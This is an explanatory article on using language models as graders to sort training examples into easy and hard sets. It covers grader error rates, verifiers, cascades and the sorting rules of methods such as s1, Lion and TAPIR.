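# Language models as graders: sorting easy from hard examples, and how far the grades can be trusted

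## What is an LLM judge, and what makes an example easy or hard?

An LLM judge is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, that is used to grade answers. Developers use judges to score chatbots, run benchmarks, and sort training questions by whether a model can already answer them.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A small model answers "the FBI", and a larger model writes out the full name. A third model, given the question and both answers, labels the answers a match, so the question goes into the easy set. If the small model had answered "the CIA", the third model would have labeled the answers a mismatch, and the question would have gone into the hard set.

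The small model being trained here is the student. The larger one is the teacher, usually a stronger model, and training a student on a teacher's answers is called distillation. In *Lion*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) credit the idea to 2015 work by Hinton and colleagues. The third model is the judge, which gives each answer a verdict of accept or reject, or sometimes a score. The reference answer is the one the judge treats as correct when grading. The teacher supplied it in the FBI case, but it can also come from an answer key or a person.

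In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge to help choose a thousand questions for teaching a model to reason. They had Qwen2.5-32B, the open Alibaba model they wanted to train, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B attempt every question. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with the reference solution. If either model got a question right, the researchers discarded it as too easy. This cut the pool from 51,581 questions to 24,496.

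The teacher, Google's Gemini, wrote the reasoning that the student would learn from, but not the reference answers. A later Claude model graded Gemini's solutions to the thousand chosen questions and accepted only 53.6% of them. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the rejected solutions because they cared more about the reasoning than the result. But if they had used Gemini's answers as references, nearly half the references for those questions would have been wrong, according to the Claude model.

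### Why use a model to grade?

A program can grade answers without a language model. A rule-based checker compares final answers by string, number or symbolic rules, and it is fast and cheap to run where it works. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains its limits by defining grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers to a question. If the set has one member, comparing strings is enough. In mathematics the set can be infinite, since 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same number, but a checker can often use the rules of algebra to recognize equivalent answers. In ordinary prose, a correct answer has too many paraphrases to list.

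The FBI example comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which points out that string matching can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. A strict program rejects "F.B.I.", while a lax one that searches for "FBI" anywhere in the reply accepts "it was not the FBI".

Older scores such as BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit by counting the words and phrases that an answer shares with the reference. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, checked several of these scores against human labels on trivia questions. On one set of answers, exact match and BLEU were among the worst graders they tried. ROUGE-L did well when scores above 0.1 counted as correct, but its results were only middling with a cutoff of 0.3. This is awkward because someone has to pick the cutoff in advance.

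Human raters can read paraphrases, but they are slow and expensive. For that reason, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used strong models in their place in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Others had already begun to try it, and both the name and the practice spread. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on measuring how uncertain a model is about its own text, a field that needs every answer marked right or wrong. LLM judges were the most common grader, appearing in 38.8% of the papers, while human labels appeared in 9%. Of the 61 papers that automated the grading, only 14 checked their grader against human judgments.

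Simpler tools are still used alongside judges. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks answers to search questions by exact matching and sends only those that fail to the judge. This saves money and lets the judge accept correct answers that exact matching missed, but any wrong answer that exact matching accepts stays accepted. A trained verifier, a model fine-tuned only to decide whether an answer matches a reference, is an intermediate option. "Grader" is the general word for judges, trained verifiers and rule-based checkers.

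### Three grading tasks

Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to use a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a score. In reference-guided grading, it also has a reference solution to work from. They devised these methods to compare chatbots, but sorting training data requires determining whether a particular student can solve a particular problem.

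Pairwise comparison is poorly suited to that, because a student can lose to its teacher with a correct but less polished answer, or win when both answers are wrong. A developer could still count wins and ties as easy, but "easy" would then mean "no worse than the teacher", which is a weaker claim than "right".

Scores can sort data once someone sets a cutoff. Jiang and colleagues used ChatGPT as both teacher and judge. It scored the teacher's and the student's answers to each instruction for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. An instruction counted as hard if the teacher's score was at least one point higher than the student's. Comparing scores makes sense for requests like "write a travel blog post", which have no single right answer, but ChatGPT is also grading its own answers against the student's.

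Matching answers to a reference is the most direct way to sort examples, because an accepted answer marks an example as easy and a rejected one marks it as hard. Chandak and colleagues distinguish matching from judging correctness without a reference. A judge with a reference only has to decide whether R means the same thing as the reference in the context of the question, whereas a judge without one has to decide whether R belongs to A(Q), which more or less requires solving the problem.

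Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than checking it directly, though Chandak and colleagues give a counterexample. If the question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, checking for a loop is simple, while comparing the student's network with the reference network can be laborious. A mismatch also wouldn't show that the student is wrong, since a correct network need not resemble the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for ordinary questions. Judges without references tend to give credit to wrong answers, while judges that rely on references alone mark down correct answers missing from the references.

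A match can also be a narrow thing. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, had GPT-5 grade answers to Korean university entrance problems, and asked it only whether the final answer equalled the official one. It ignored the quality of the reasoning. Under that rule, a student that reaches the right number by a bad argument has an easy question on its record. (Other prompts do ask the judge to look at the reasoning.)

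### Hard for whom, and when?

In this setting, a hard question is one that a particular student gets wrong at a particular point in its training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, define a question's difficulty as 1 − p, where p is the probability that a new answer from the current student is correct. They can't observe p, so they sample several answers and use the pass rate, the share that the grader accepts.

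Because p depends on the student as well as the question, it changes as the student learns. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 grade-school maths problems while they trained a small Qwen model, sampling 32 answers per problem at each checkpoint. The average pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. At the start, 270 problems were in the middle band, with pass rates between 0.375 and 0.625. By the end, only 56 of those were still there, and 104 others had moved in. Some of this movement is noise, because with 32 samples the measured rate for a problem that the student solves half the time is typically off by about nine percentage points. But noise of that size cannot account for four in five problems leaving the band.

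The ranking of problems from easiest to hardest was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. So an old difficulty ranking stays useful for longer than an old list of "medium" questions. *DARE* (2026) found that, in experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, the existing methods of estimating difficulty began to lose accuracy after about 40 training steps.

Researchers also disagree about whose failures make an example hard, so two papers that both report training on "hard" data can mean nearly opposite things. Jiang and colleagues call an instruction hard when the student does worse on it than the teacher. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) instead averages the accuracy of student and teacher over 16 attempts each, and calls a problem hard if the average is below 0.1. A problem that the teacher always solves and the student never solves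 would average 0.5, which makes it medium by this definition but about as hard as a problem can be by Jiang and colleagues' definition.

How hard a question is for a model has little to do with how hard people find it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of models. It used a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)) of correctly answering a question of difficulty β. The paper then compared these estimates with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps correlated moderately with estimated difficulty on grade-school word problems (0.49) but not on competition mathematics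 (−0.08).

Park and colleagues had a better human measure of difficulty, the official error rates of hundreds of thousands of Korean examinees on 339 problems. These rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy from problem to problem when the models had to answer at once, and 18% when they could reason first. The relationship is real but far too weak to sort data with. Models are also poor at guessing what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates agreed more with each other than with real exam results, and that larger models were not reliably better. To learn which problems are hard for a given student, a developer has to test that student on them.

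### What a rejection can mean

It is tempting to read a rejected answer as proof that the question is beyond the student. There are several duller explanations.

The student may fail a problem by chance. If it solves a problem four times in five, a single attempt will put that problem in the hard set 20% of the time. Muennighoff and colleagues tested two models on each question partly to guard against this. More samples help, but *DRIFT* (2026) warns that even a pass rate from 8 or 16 answers can vary substantially with no change in the student.

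The reference answer may be wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors. The share is higher among the questions a capable student fails, because it will "fail" most of those whose answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes the same effect with mislabeled pictures in image benchmarks.

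The question may be ambiguous. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed the apparent failures of leading models. One problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two conventions to use, which give energies that differ by a factor of four.

The grader may also have made a mistake. In another of their cases, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the rule-based checker scored the model's answer zero.

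To count how often each explanation applied, Ansari and colleagues reviewed 250 questions from four of their benchmarks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In 143 cases the question or its reference was defective, in 95 the grader was wrong, and in 12 the model was wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol solves nearly all well-posed problems of this kind, so most of its apparent failures come from defective questions or grading errors. A weaker model, such as a typical student, would have many more real failures, so these proportions should not be applied to it. Of the 95 grading mistakes, 88 came from the two benchmarks that use rule-based checkers rather than LLM judges.

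A grader can go wrong in two ways, and each spoils a different set.

| | The student's answer is right | The student's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | Correct accept: the question goes into the easy set | False accept: a question the student got wrong goes into the easy set |
| **Grader rejects** | False reject: a question the student got right goes into the hard set | Correct reject: the question goes into the hard set |

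The false-accept rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The false-reject rate, r, is the share of right answers that it rejects. "Right" in the table means correct, even if the answer doesn't match the reference. If the reference is wrong, a judge can match answers against it perfectly and still produce a false reject.

False rejects are easier to find than false accepts because people look for them. The reviewers in the physics study started from failures, and *Jais 3* audited only the questions that at least one strong model had got wrong. Neither procedure can catch a wrong answer that the grader marked correct on a question every model appeared to pass. If a developer then discards the easy set, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, the training data loses a question that the student still cannot answer.

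The table also classifies answers, but we want to sort questions. If a model slips on an easy question, the grader is right to reject the answer (a correct reject), yet the question ends up in the hard set. Similarly, a lucky guess on a hard question is a correct accept that puts the question in the easy set. Even a perfect grader would not prevent these sorting errors.

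## How does a judge decide that two answers match?

Like any language model, a judge generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Someone has to write its prompt and then turn the reply into an accept or a reject. One example is the prompt Muennighoff and colleagues used to filter the s1 questions.

### One grading call

Muennighoff and colleagues told Claude that it was "an AI assistant for grading a science problem" and asked it to compare a student's attempt with the correct answer. If the expected solution ends in a number or a choice, "there should be no ambiguity". If the expected solution is a whole argument, Claude should assess the attempt's reasoning, using the correct answer where it helps. The rule for arguments matters because the question pool included Stanford qualifying exams in probability, and a proof has no final answer to compare. The problem, the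 attempt and the correct answer followed the instructions in labeled blocks. Claude had to explain its reasoning, then finish with a new line containing only "Yes" or "No".

Some prompts for judges leave out the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this when using small general-purpose models as judges, to keep them from overthinking. The judge can need the question, though. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected maths answers that are hard to grade, and one of the problems is whether a stopped clock or a clock that is one minute slow shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is a full sentence about the stopped clock, and the student's answer is "stopped". They match, but it is hard to be sure without seeing the question.

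The next step is to find the final answer, which may come after pages of working. For a rule-based checker, the developer tells the student to put its final answer in a marked box, and the program reads only the box. If the student forgets the box, the program has nothing to compare. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Muennighoff and colleagues avoided the problem by giving Claude the whole attempt. Huang and colleagues gave their judges only the extracted answer, which shortens the prompt but hides the student's reasoning.

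The judge then compares the two answers by writing out an argument, because it has no built-in test of equality. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference is π/4 and the student's answer is 45°. A small reasoning model wrote that one angle was in radians and the other in degrees, multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4, and accepted the answer. A language model generates each token from all the text before it, so the verdict could draw on the conversion already written out.

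Longer reasoning doesn't always make a better judge. On answers to questions from DeepScaleR, a maths training set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons at length accepted only 77% of the right answers, while a Qwen model of the same size that reasons briefly accepted 95%. Huang and colleagues think small models can overthink straightforward cases. Reasoning also takes time. Xu and colleagues built two versions of a small grader, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that writes an analysis first. Training other models with the two graders gave similar results, but took about 19 hours with the first and 54 with the second.

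Finally, a program reads the verdict from a specified place in the judge's output, which for the s1 prompt is the last line. Other researchers ask for a 1 or a 0 in a box, or for "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". If the judge doesn't follow the format, the program can't read a verdict, and the developer has to decide whether to ask again, drop the question or count the answer as rejected. Counting it as rejected is the easiest to program, but it puts questions in the student's hard set because of the judge's formatting mistakes.

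### Five answers to one question

Suppose the question is "How many hours does a train moving at 60 km/h take to travel 30 km?" and the reference answer is "1/2 hour". The table shows the verdict each kind of grader should reach on five student answers if it works as designed. The string matcher compares characters, while the symbolic checker first converts the answers into mathematical expressions. Both read only the final answer, but the judge reads everything.

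| Student's answer | String matcher | Symbolic checker | Judge with the s1 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2 hour" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "0.5 hour" | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "1/2" | Reject | Depends on how it handles units | Accept |
| "60 − 30 = 30, and 30 minutes is 1/2 hour" | Accept | Accept | Accept, because the final answer matches |
| "Travel time is speed divided by distance, so the journey takes exactly 2 hours" | Reject | Reject | Reject |

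The first four answers are all correct, but the string matcher would send two of them to the hard set. More sophisticated rules can also fail when units are missing. Xu and colleagues list 18.8 against 18.8° as a right answer that rules may reject. A judge can accept a bare "1/2" here because the question asked for hours. If the question had only asked how long the journey takes, a strict judge could reasonably reject "1/2", since it could mean half a minute.

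The fourth student subtracted a distance from a speed, which makes no sense, and got the right answer by luck. A judge that reads the whole attempt can detect this, unlike a checker that reads only the final answer, so the judge's verdict depends on its instructions. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false accept depends on what the developer wants to reward. When sorting questions by difficulty, there is a good case for rejecting such an answer, since this student will fail when the numbers change.

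The fifth answer sounds confident, but with a reference the judge only has to see that 2 hours is not 1/2 hour.

### How often do rules fail?

Huang and colleagues measured the error rates of three widely used rule-based checkers. The one from the training library VERL mostly compares strings, while those from Qwen and Hugging Face can parse mathematical notation. The checkers were tested on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to questions from four maths training sets. GPT-4o labeled whether each answer matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample.

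They reported precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Recall is 1 − r, where r is the false-reject rate. On the maths questions, every checker had a precision of at least 0.99. Average recall was 0.86 for the VERL checker, 0.92 for Qwen's and 0.93 for Hugging Face's, so the checkers rejected between 7% and 14% of right answers. On questions from general science and other subjects, precision was still at least 0.98, but recall fell to 0.35 for the VERL checker, 0.58 for Qwen's and 0.47 for Hugging Face's, so they rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers.

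High precision does not guarantee a low false-accept rate. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a checker accepts 84 of them and one of the ten wrong answers. Its precision is almost 0.99, but its false-accept rate is 10%.

Xu and colleagues found that a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected many correct answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each, and collected the 226,000 boxed answers that the checker rejected. Two language models then regraded these answers, and both accepted 87,000 of them (38.5%). The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that 199 were correct.

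These results are closer than they look, because 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, while r is the share of right answers that were rejected. The model in the TinyV study wrote about a million answers, most of them presumably right, and Prime Verifier rejected at most 226,000 boxed ones. Even if all the remaining answers were right, the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers would make r about 10%, which is within the range that Huang and colleagues found. But 38.5% is more relevant to anyone who wants a clean hard set, because the hard set is made of rejections.

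Some of the 87,000 are debatable. Xu and colleagues count 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7 and 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, but whether those answers are right depends on how much precision the question demands. The most common cause of false rejects, though, was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as a range written as (−∞, −5) in one and k < −5 in the other.

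Rules have more trouble when the answer is a complicated formula. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) show that Hugging Face's checker can fail to match −4in with −4ni when the two use different typesetting for the i. They also collected cases where this checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had two human annotators decide which was correct. In the 168 cases where the annotators agreed, o3 was right 94% of the time. The sample leaves out every case where the two graders agreed, including any where both were wrong, so the 94% doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy.

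The sample also shows that rules can accept wrong answers. The annotators labeled 93 of the 168 pairs "Not Equivalent", and o3 made only 10 mistakes in total, so the rule-based checker must have wrongly accepted at least 83 answers. The sample can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because the researchers selected equal numbers of disagreements in each direction. But the errors suggest that the near-perfect precision on ordinary maths questions may not carry over to harder formats.

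A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers graded mathematically equivalent rewrites of reference answers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Developers who report only that they used "a rule-based checker" therefore leave out important information.

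Replacing rules with a model does not always improve grading. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on a set of 500 maths problems and accepted no wrong ones. A model-based grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

A judge's verdicts can also contradict each other. Aggarwal and colleagues needed reference answers for new problems, so they had a model answer each problem eight times and looked for a majority answer. To group the answers, they had a judge decide whether each pair matched. Sometimes it matched the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. They resolved these contradictions by checking each pair against the judge's verdicts on the other answers, and kept a reference only if at least five of the eight answers ended up in one group.

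### Trained verifiers and cascades

General-purpose models can be slow and unreliable at matching answers, so several groups have trained verifiers for the task. Huang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model grade thousands of answers, then trained it on the gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's. They compared it with two existing verifiers, xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and general-verifier, which reasons first.

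The comparison used only answers that the Hugging Face checker had failed to accept, which makes it a hard test. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B found 51% of the right answers among them, with a precision of 0.84. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, found 62% with a precision of 0.79. A 3-billion-parameter xVerify found 78%, and general-verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, found 86%, both with a precision of 0.90. On this task, training for the job was worth more than a larger model. (A direct verdict also leaves no intermediate reasoning for a misleading answer to influence.)

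A model that rechecks only the answers that rules reject, as in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, forms a cascade with them. Suppose the rules have false-accept rate a₁ and false-reject rate r₁, and the model has rates a₂ and r₂ on the answers that the rules reject. The cascade's rates are then

a = a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂ and r = r₁r₂.

The cascade rejects an answer only if both graders reject it, so adding the second grader can only lower the false-reject rate and can only raise the false-accept rate. On the DeepScaleR questions, the Hugging Face checker rejected 6.5% of right answers, and general-verifier also rejected 20% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.3%, which agrees with the cascade's measured recall of 0.987.

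| Grader on DeepScaleR questions | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision in a cascade | Recall in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face rules | 0.995 | 0.935 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.986 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.993 | 0.938 | 0.993 | 0.974 |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.992 | 0.977 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.991 | 0.965 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

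Huang and colleagues' results show that even a poor judge can be useful in a cascade. On its own, the DeepSeek model is much worse than the rules, but it recovers about half of the right answers they miss. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify has almost the same recall as the rules, and combining them still helps because they miss different answers. Precision falls by at most about one percentage point here, but it would fall more for a weak student, because the second grader would have more wrong answers to accept by mistake.

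TinyV is a verifier trained for this role. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 examples, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Some examples were real rejections by Prime Verifier, and others were variations written by a larger model. TinyV is given the question, the reference answer and the student's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". Because it rechecks only rejections and writes no reasoning, it added just 6% to the computing resources used in a training run. A cascade that Huang and colleagues built with a small reasoning model added 25.7% to training time in their own set-up.

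This saving matters most when a student generates answers throughout training and each one needs a grade. Sorting a dataset once takes fewer grades. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only about 103,000, two per question, and could afford to use Claude for them.

### Scores and probabilities

A verdict of "Yes" or "No" discards information. Before a model generates a token, it assigns a probability to every token it might produce, and it may write "Yes" whether the probability of "Yes" was 51% or 99%. A developer with access to these probabilities can use them as a score.

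Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this by asking the judge whether a solution is correct and telling it to answer only Yes or No. They then read the probabilities of the two words and compute

s = 1 / (1 + (p(No)/p(Yes))^(1/τ)).

Scores below a chosen threshold are set to zero. The temperature τ controls how sharply the score responds to the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With τ = 1, the formula reduces to p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)). If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other tokens, the score is 0.75. With τ = 0.5, the same probabilities give a score of 0.9.

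Shen and colleagues compared this with four other signals. In the first, the judge uses a reference solution to give the student's solution a numeric score, for instance from 1 to 10. In the second, it scores the solution from 1 to 10 using a fixed list of criteria and no reference. The third is token likelihood, the average probability that the judge assigns to the tokens in the student's solution. The fourth comes from a classifier, a model trained to output the probability that a solution is correct, without writing any text.

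For each question, the test compared one right and one wrong solution from a student model. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each signal scored the right solution higher. Guessing would succeed about half the time. The questions included 200 each from GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of grade-school word problems, and 78 from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B was the judge for every signal except the classifier.

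| Signal | Sees a reference? | GSM8K | SVAMP | AIME | Seconds on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric score with a reference | Yes | 86.5 | 87.5 | 97.4 | 360 |
| Score from 1 to 10 with criteria | No | 74.5 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 152 |
| Yes/No probability | No | 88.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 49 |
| Token likelihood | No | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 93 |
| Trained classifier | No | 87.5 | 80.5 | – | 56 |

The Yes/No probability was the fastest signal and did best on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, even without a reference. But it beat the numeric score there by only three questions, which could easily be chance. The test also favours fine-grained signals, because a pair counts as correct only if the right solution scores strictly higher. A judge that gives both solutions an 8 fails that pair, while exact ties between probabilities are rare.

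On AIME, the numeric score with a reference did best, beating the Yes/No probability by five questions. This advantage may come more from the reference than from the scoring format. Shen and colleagues did not test a Yes/No probability with a reference, which would be the most useful combination for matching answers.

Token likelihood is the least dependable of these signals. With Google's Gemma3-12B as the judge, it ranked 49.5% of the GSM8K pairs correctly, and 37.2% of the AIME pairs, which is worse than guessing. It measures how closely a solution resembles what the judge would have written, so a correct solution in an unfamiliar style can score below an incorrect one in a familiar style. The classifier was trained on GSM8K solutions, and its accuracy fell by seven points on SVAMP.

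Ranking pairs is also easier than sorting questions. A judge that gives every right solution 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90 would score perfectly on this test, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would put every question in the easy set. A cutoff of 0.92 would sort them perfectly. To find that cutoff, the developer needs a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong.

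## How are verdicts turned into easy and hard sets?

A sorting rule uses the judge's scores or verdicts on a question to assign it to a set. Some rules measure how far the student falls short of its teacher. Others check whether the student reaches the reference answer, or count how often it does. The right rule depends on how the student will be trained. A student can learn from questions it always fails if it copies a teacher's solutions, but not if it learns only from its own attempts.

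### Lion: a gap of one point

Jiang and colleagues trained their student, Lion, from LLaMA, an open model from Meta. They started with 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset that an OpenAI model had expanded from 175 examples. They put all 52,000 in both a training pool, used in the next round, and a cache, which kept every instruction so far. Each of the three rounds had four steps.

1. ChatGPT, as the teacher, answers the instructions in the training pool, and the student trains on those answers.
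2. The student and the teacher both answer every instruction in the cache. ChatGPT, now as the judge, scores the two answers, then scores them again in the opposite order to offset position bias (a change of verdict caused by the order of the answers). The researchers average each model's two scores.
3. The gap d is the teacher's average minus the student's average. If d is at least 1.0, the instruction is hard. Otherwise it is easy.
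4. ChatGPT writes 6,000 new instructions, half modelled on hard instructions and half on easy ones. These replace the training pool and join the cache.

Suppose one instruction asks for a program that finds the longest palindrome in a string, and the judge gives these scores:

| | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answer shown first | 9 | 7 |
| Student's answer shown first | 8 | 8 |
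| Average | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The gap d is 1.0, just large enough for the instruction to count as hard. With only the first ordering, d would have been 2, and with only the second it would have been 0. When the judge gives whole-number scores, d changes in steps of half a point, so one more point for the student in either run would have lowered d to 0.5 and put the instruction in the easy set.

ChatGPT might then use the palindrome task as an example for writing a new instruction of the same type in the same domain. When the example is an easy instruction, ChatGPT stays in the same domain but writes a rarer instruction, which adds variety and helps keep the student from forgetting what it already knows. Jiang and colleagues accepted a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction in the cache was below 0.7. Three rounds added 18,000 instructions, bringing the total to 70,000.

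The even split favours hard instructions when they are in the minority. If a tenth of the cache is hard, each hard instruction is nine times as likely as each easy one to serve as the model for a new one. Jiang and colleagues wanted this emphasis because hard instructions account for most of the average gap between student and teacher. But hard instructions become easy as the student masters them, so a fixed hard set would run out. They therefore generated new instructions and rescored the whole cache in every round. Rescoring also tests whether an instruction modelled on a hard one is hard itself. The scoring takes many calls to the judge, with 104,000 in the first pass alone.

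### TAPIR and its minus sign

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Instruction-following Abilities of Large Language Models with Task-aware Curriculum Planning*, sorted the Alpaca instructions with a similar rule. In their method, TAPIR, the student first trains on all 52,000 instructions with ChatGPT's answers. It then answers the same instructions itself, and ChatGPT scores both sets of answers from 1 to 10, again in both orders. The paper defines an instruction's "Model Fitting Difficulty" as

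MFD(x) = f(x, ỹ) − f(x, y),

where y is the teacher's answer to instruction x, ỹ is the student's answer, and f is the judge's score. The hard set contains every instruction whose MFD is above a threshold δ, which Yue and colleagues set to 2.

Taken literally, the formula selects the wrong instructions. If the student scores 6 and the teacher 9, MFD is −3 and the instruction is left out of the hard set, but if the scores are reversed, MFD is 3 and the instruction is included. The formula is the same in the preprint and the published paper.

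The intended score is probably the teacher's minus the student's, with the two terms swapped by mistake in the printed formula. Yue and colleagues write that they want instructions the student finds difficult, and an appendix describes the threshold as "a gap of 2 points between the student and the teacher". About 11,000 instructions passed, or 21% of the total, and a small student that had just learned to imitate ChatGPT is unlikely to have beaten it by more than two points on that many. If so, TAPIR's rule is Lion's with a higher cutoff, and a reimplementation would need to reverse the printed sign.

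The appendix also explains the choice of 2 as the threshold. Most instructions had a gap of zero because the student had learned to fit them, so a threshold of 3 or more would have left too few examples and too little variety. A smaller gap might not mean much and could come from position bias. This is a reasonable way to pick a cutoff, but it relies on the distribution of the scores rather than on answers known to be right or wrong. An instruction with a gap of 1.5 counts as hard in Lion but not in TAPIR, and neither paper tests which label is more accurate.

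In both methods, the student trains on the original instructions before the judge first scores it. A hard instruction is therefore one that the student still answers poorly after training on the teacher's answer, while an easy one may be one that it has only just learned to answer.

TAPIR then trains the student over three rounds with a rising emphasis on hard examples. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is in outline

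L = α × (loss on hard examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on the others).

The weight α rises by 0.2 per round, from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. At α = 1, the student would train only on hard examples and might forget basic tasks. Another reason for caution is that existing distillation losses perform poorly when most examples are difficult, partly because training becomes unstable, as He, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *DA-KD*.

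As in Lion, the teacher expands the hard set. ChatGPT wrote 19,000 new examples for the first round and 20,000 for each of the next two, bringing the total from 11,000 to 70,000. But in the published algorithm, Yue and colleagues score the Alpaca instructions only once, before the rounds begin. They ask the teacher for new instructions of similar difficulty and do not filter them by score.

The researchers also set quotas by type of task. Maths and reasoning each get a sixth of the data, writing code and debugging it each get a twelfth, and the remaining types share the other half. A student model trained on this data therefore sees a lot of maths because of the quota as well as because the judge found it hard.

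### s1: two failed attempts

The rule that Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1 needs no scores and no teacher: a question stays only if Claude rejects the attempts of both Qwen models. This was one step in a longer process:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions from 16 sources | 59,029 |
| Remove questions that caused errors when calling Gemini | 54,116 |
| Remove questions with formatting problems | 51,581 |
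| Remove questions that either Qwen model solved | 24,496 |
| Sample across subjects, favouring long reasoning | 1,000 |

In the last step, Claude sorted the questions into subjects such as geometry and combinatorics. The researchers repeatedly chose a subject at random and then drew a question from it, giving better odds to questions on which Gemini had written more reasoning. The final thousand questions cover 50 subjects.

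The difficulty filter, which kept only questions that both Qwen models got wrong, applied to just 616 of the thousand. Muennighoff and colleagues picked the other 384 directly from the pool of 51,581, because those questions came from datasets they already considered good enough.

The second model makes the filter stricter. If the two models solve a question with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their successes are independent, the question survives with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If the larger model solves it 80% of the time and the smaller one 50%, adding the smaller model lowers the chance that the question survives from 20% to 10%.

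The same arithmetic applies to multiple-choice questions, and the pool included questions from standardized tests such as the SAT and LSAT. If neither model knows the answer and both guess among four options, at least one will be right 44% of the time, so the filter would throw out nearly half of the questions that were too hard for both models.

### Pass-rate bands

The rules so far keep the questions that the student fails. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and learns from a reward for each one, developers often keep the questions that the model solves only some of the time. This choice follows from the mathematics of a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

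For each question, the student writes a group of answers, and a grader gives each answer a reward, here 1 if right and 0 if wrong. GRPO converts the reward rᵢ of answer i into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

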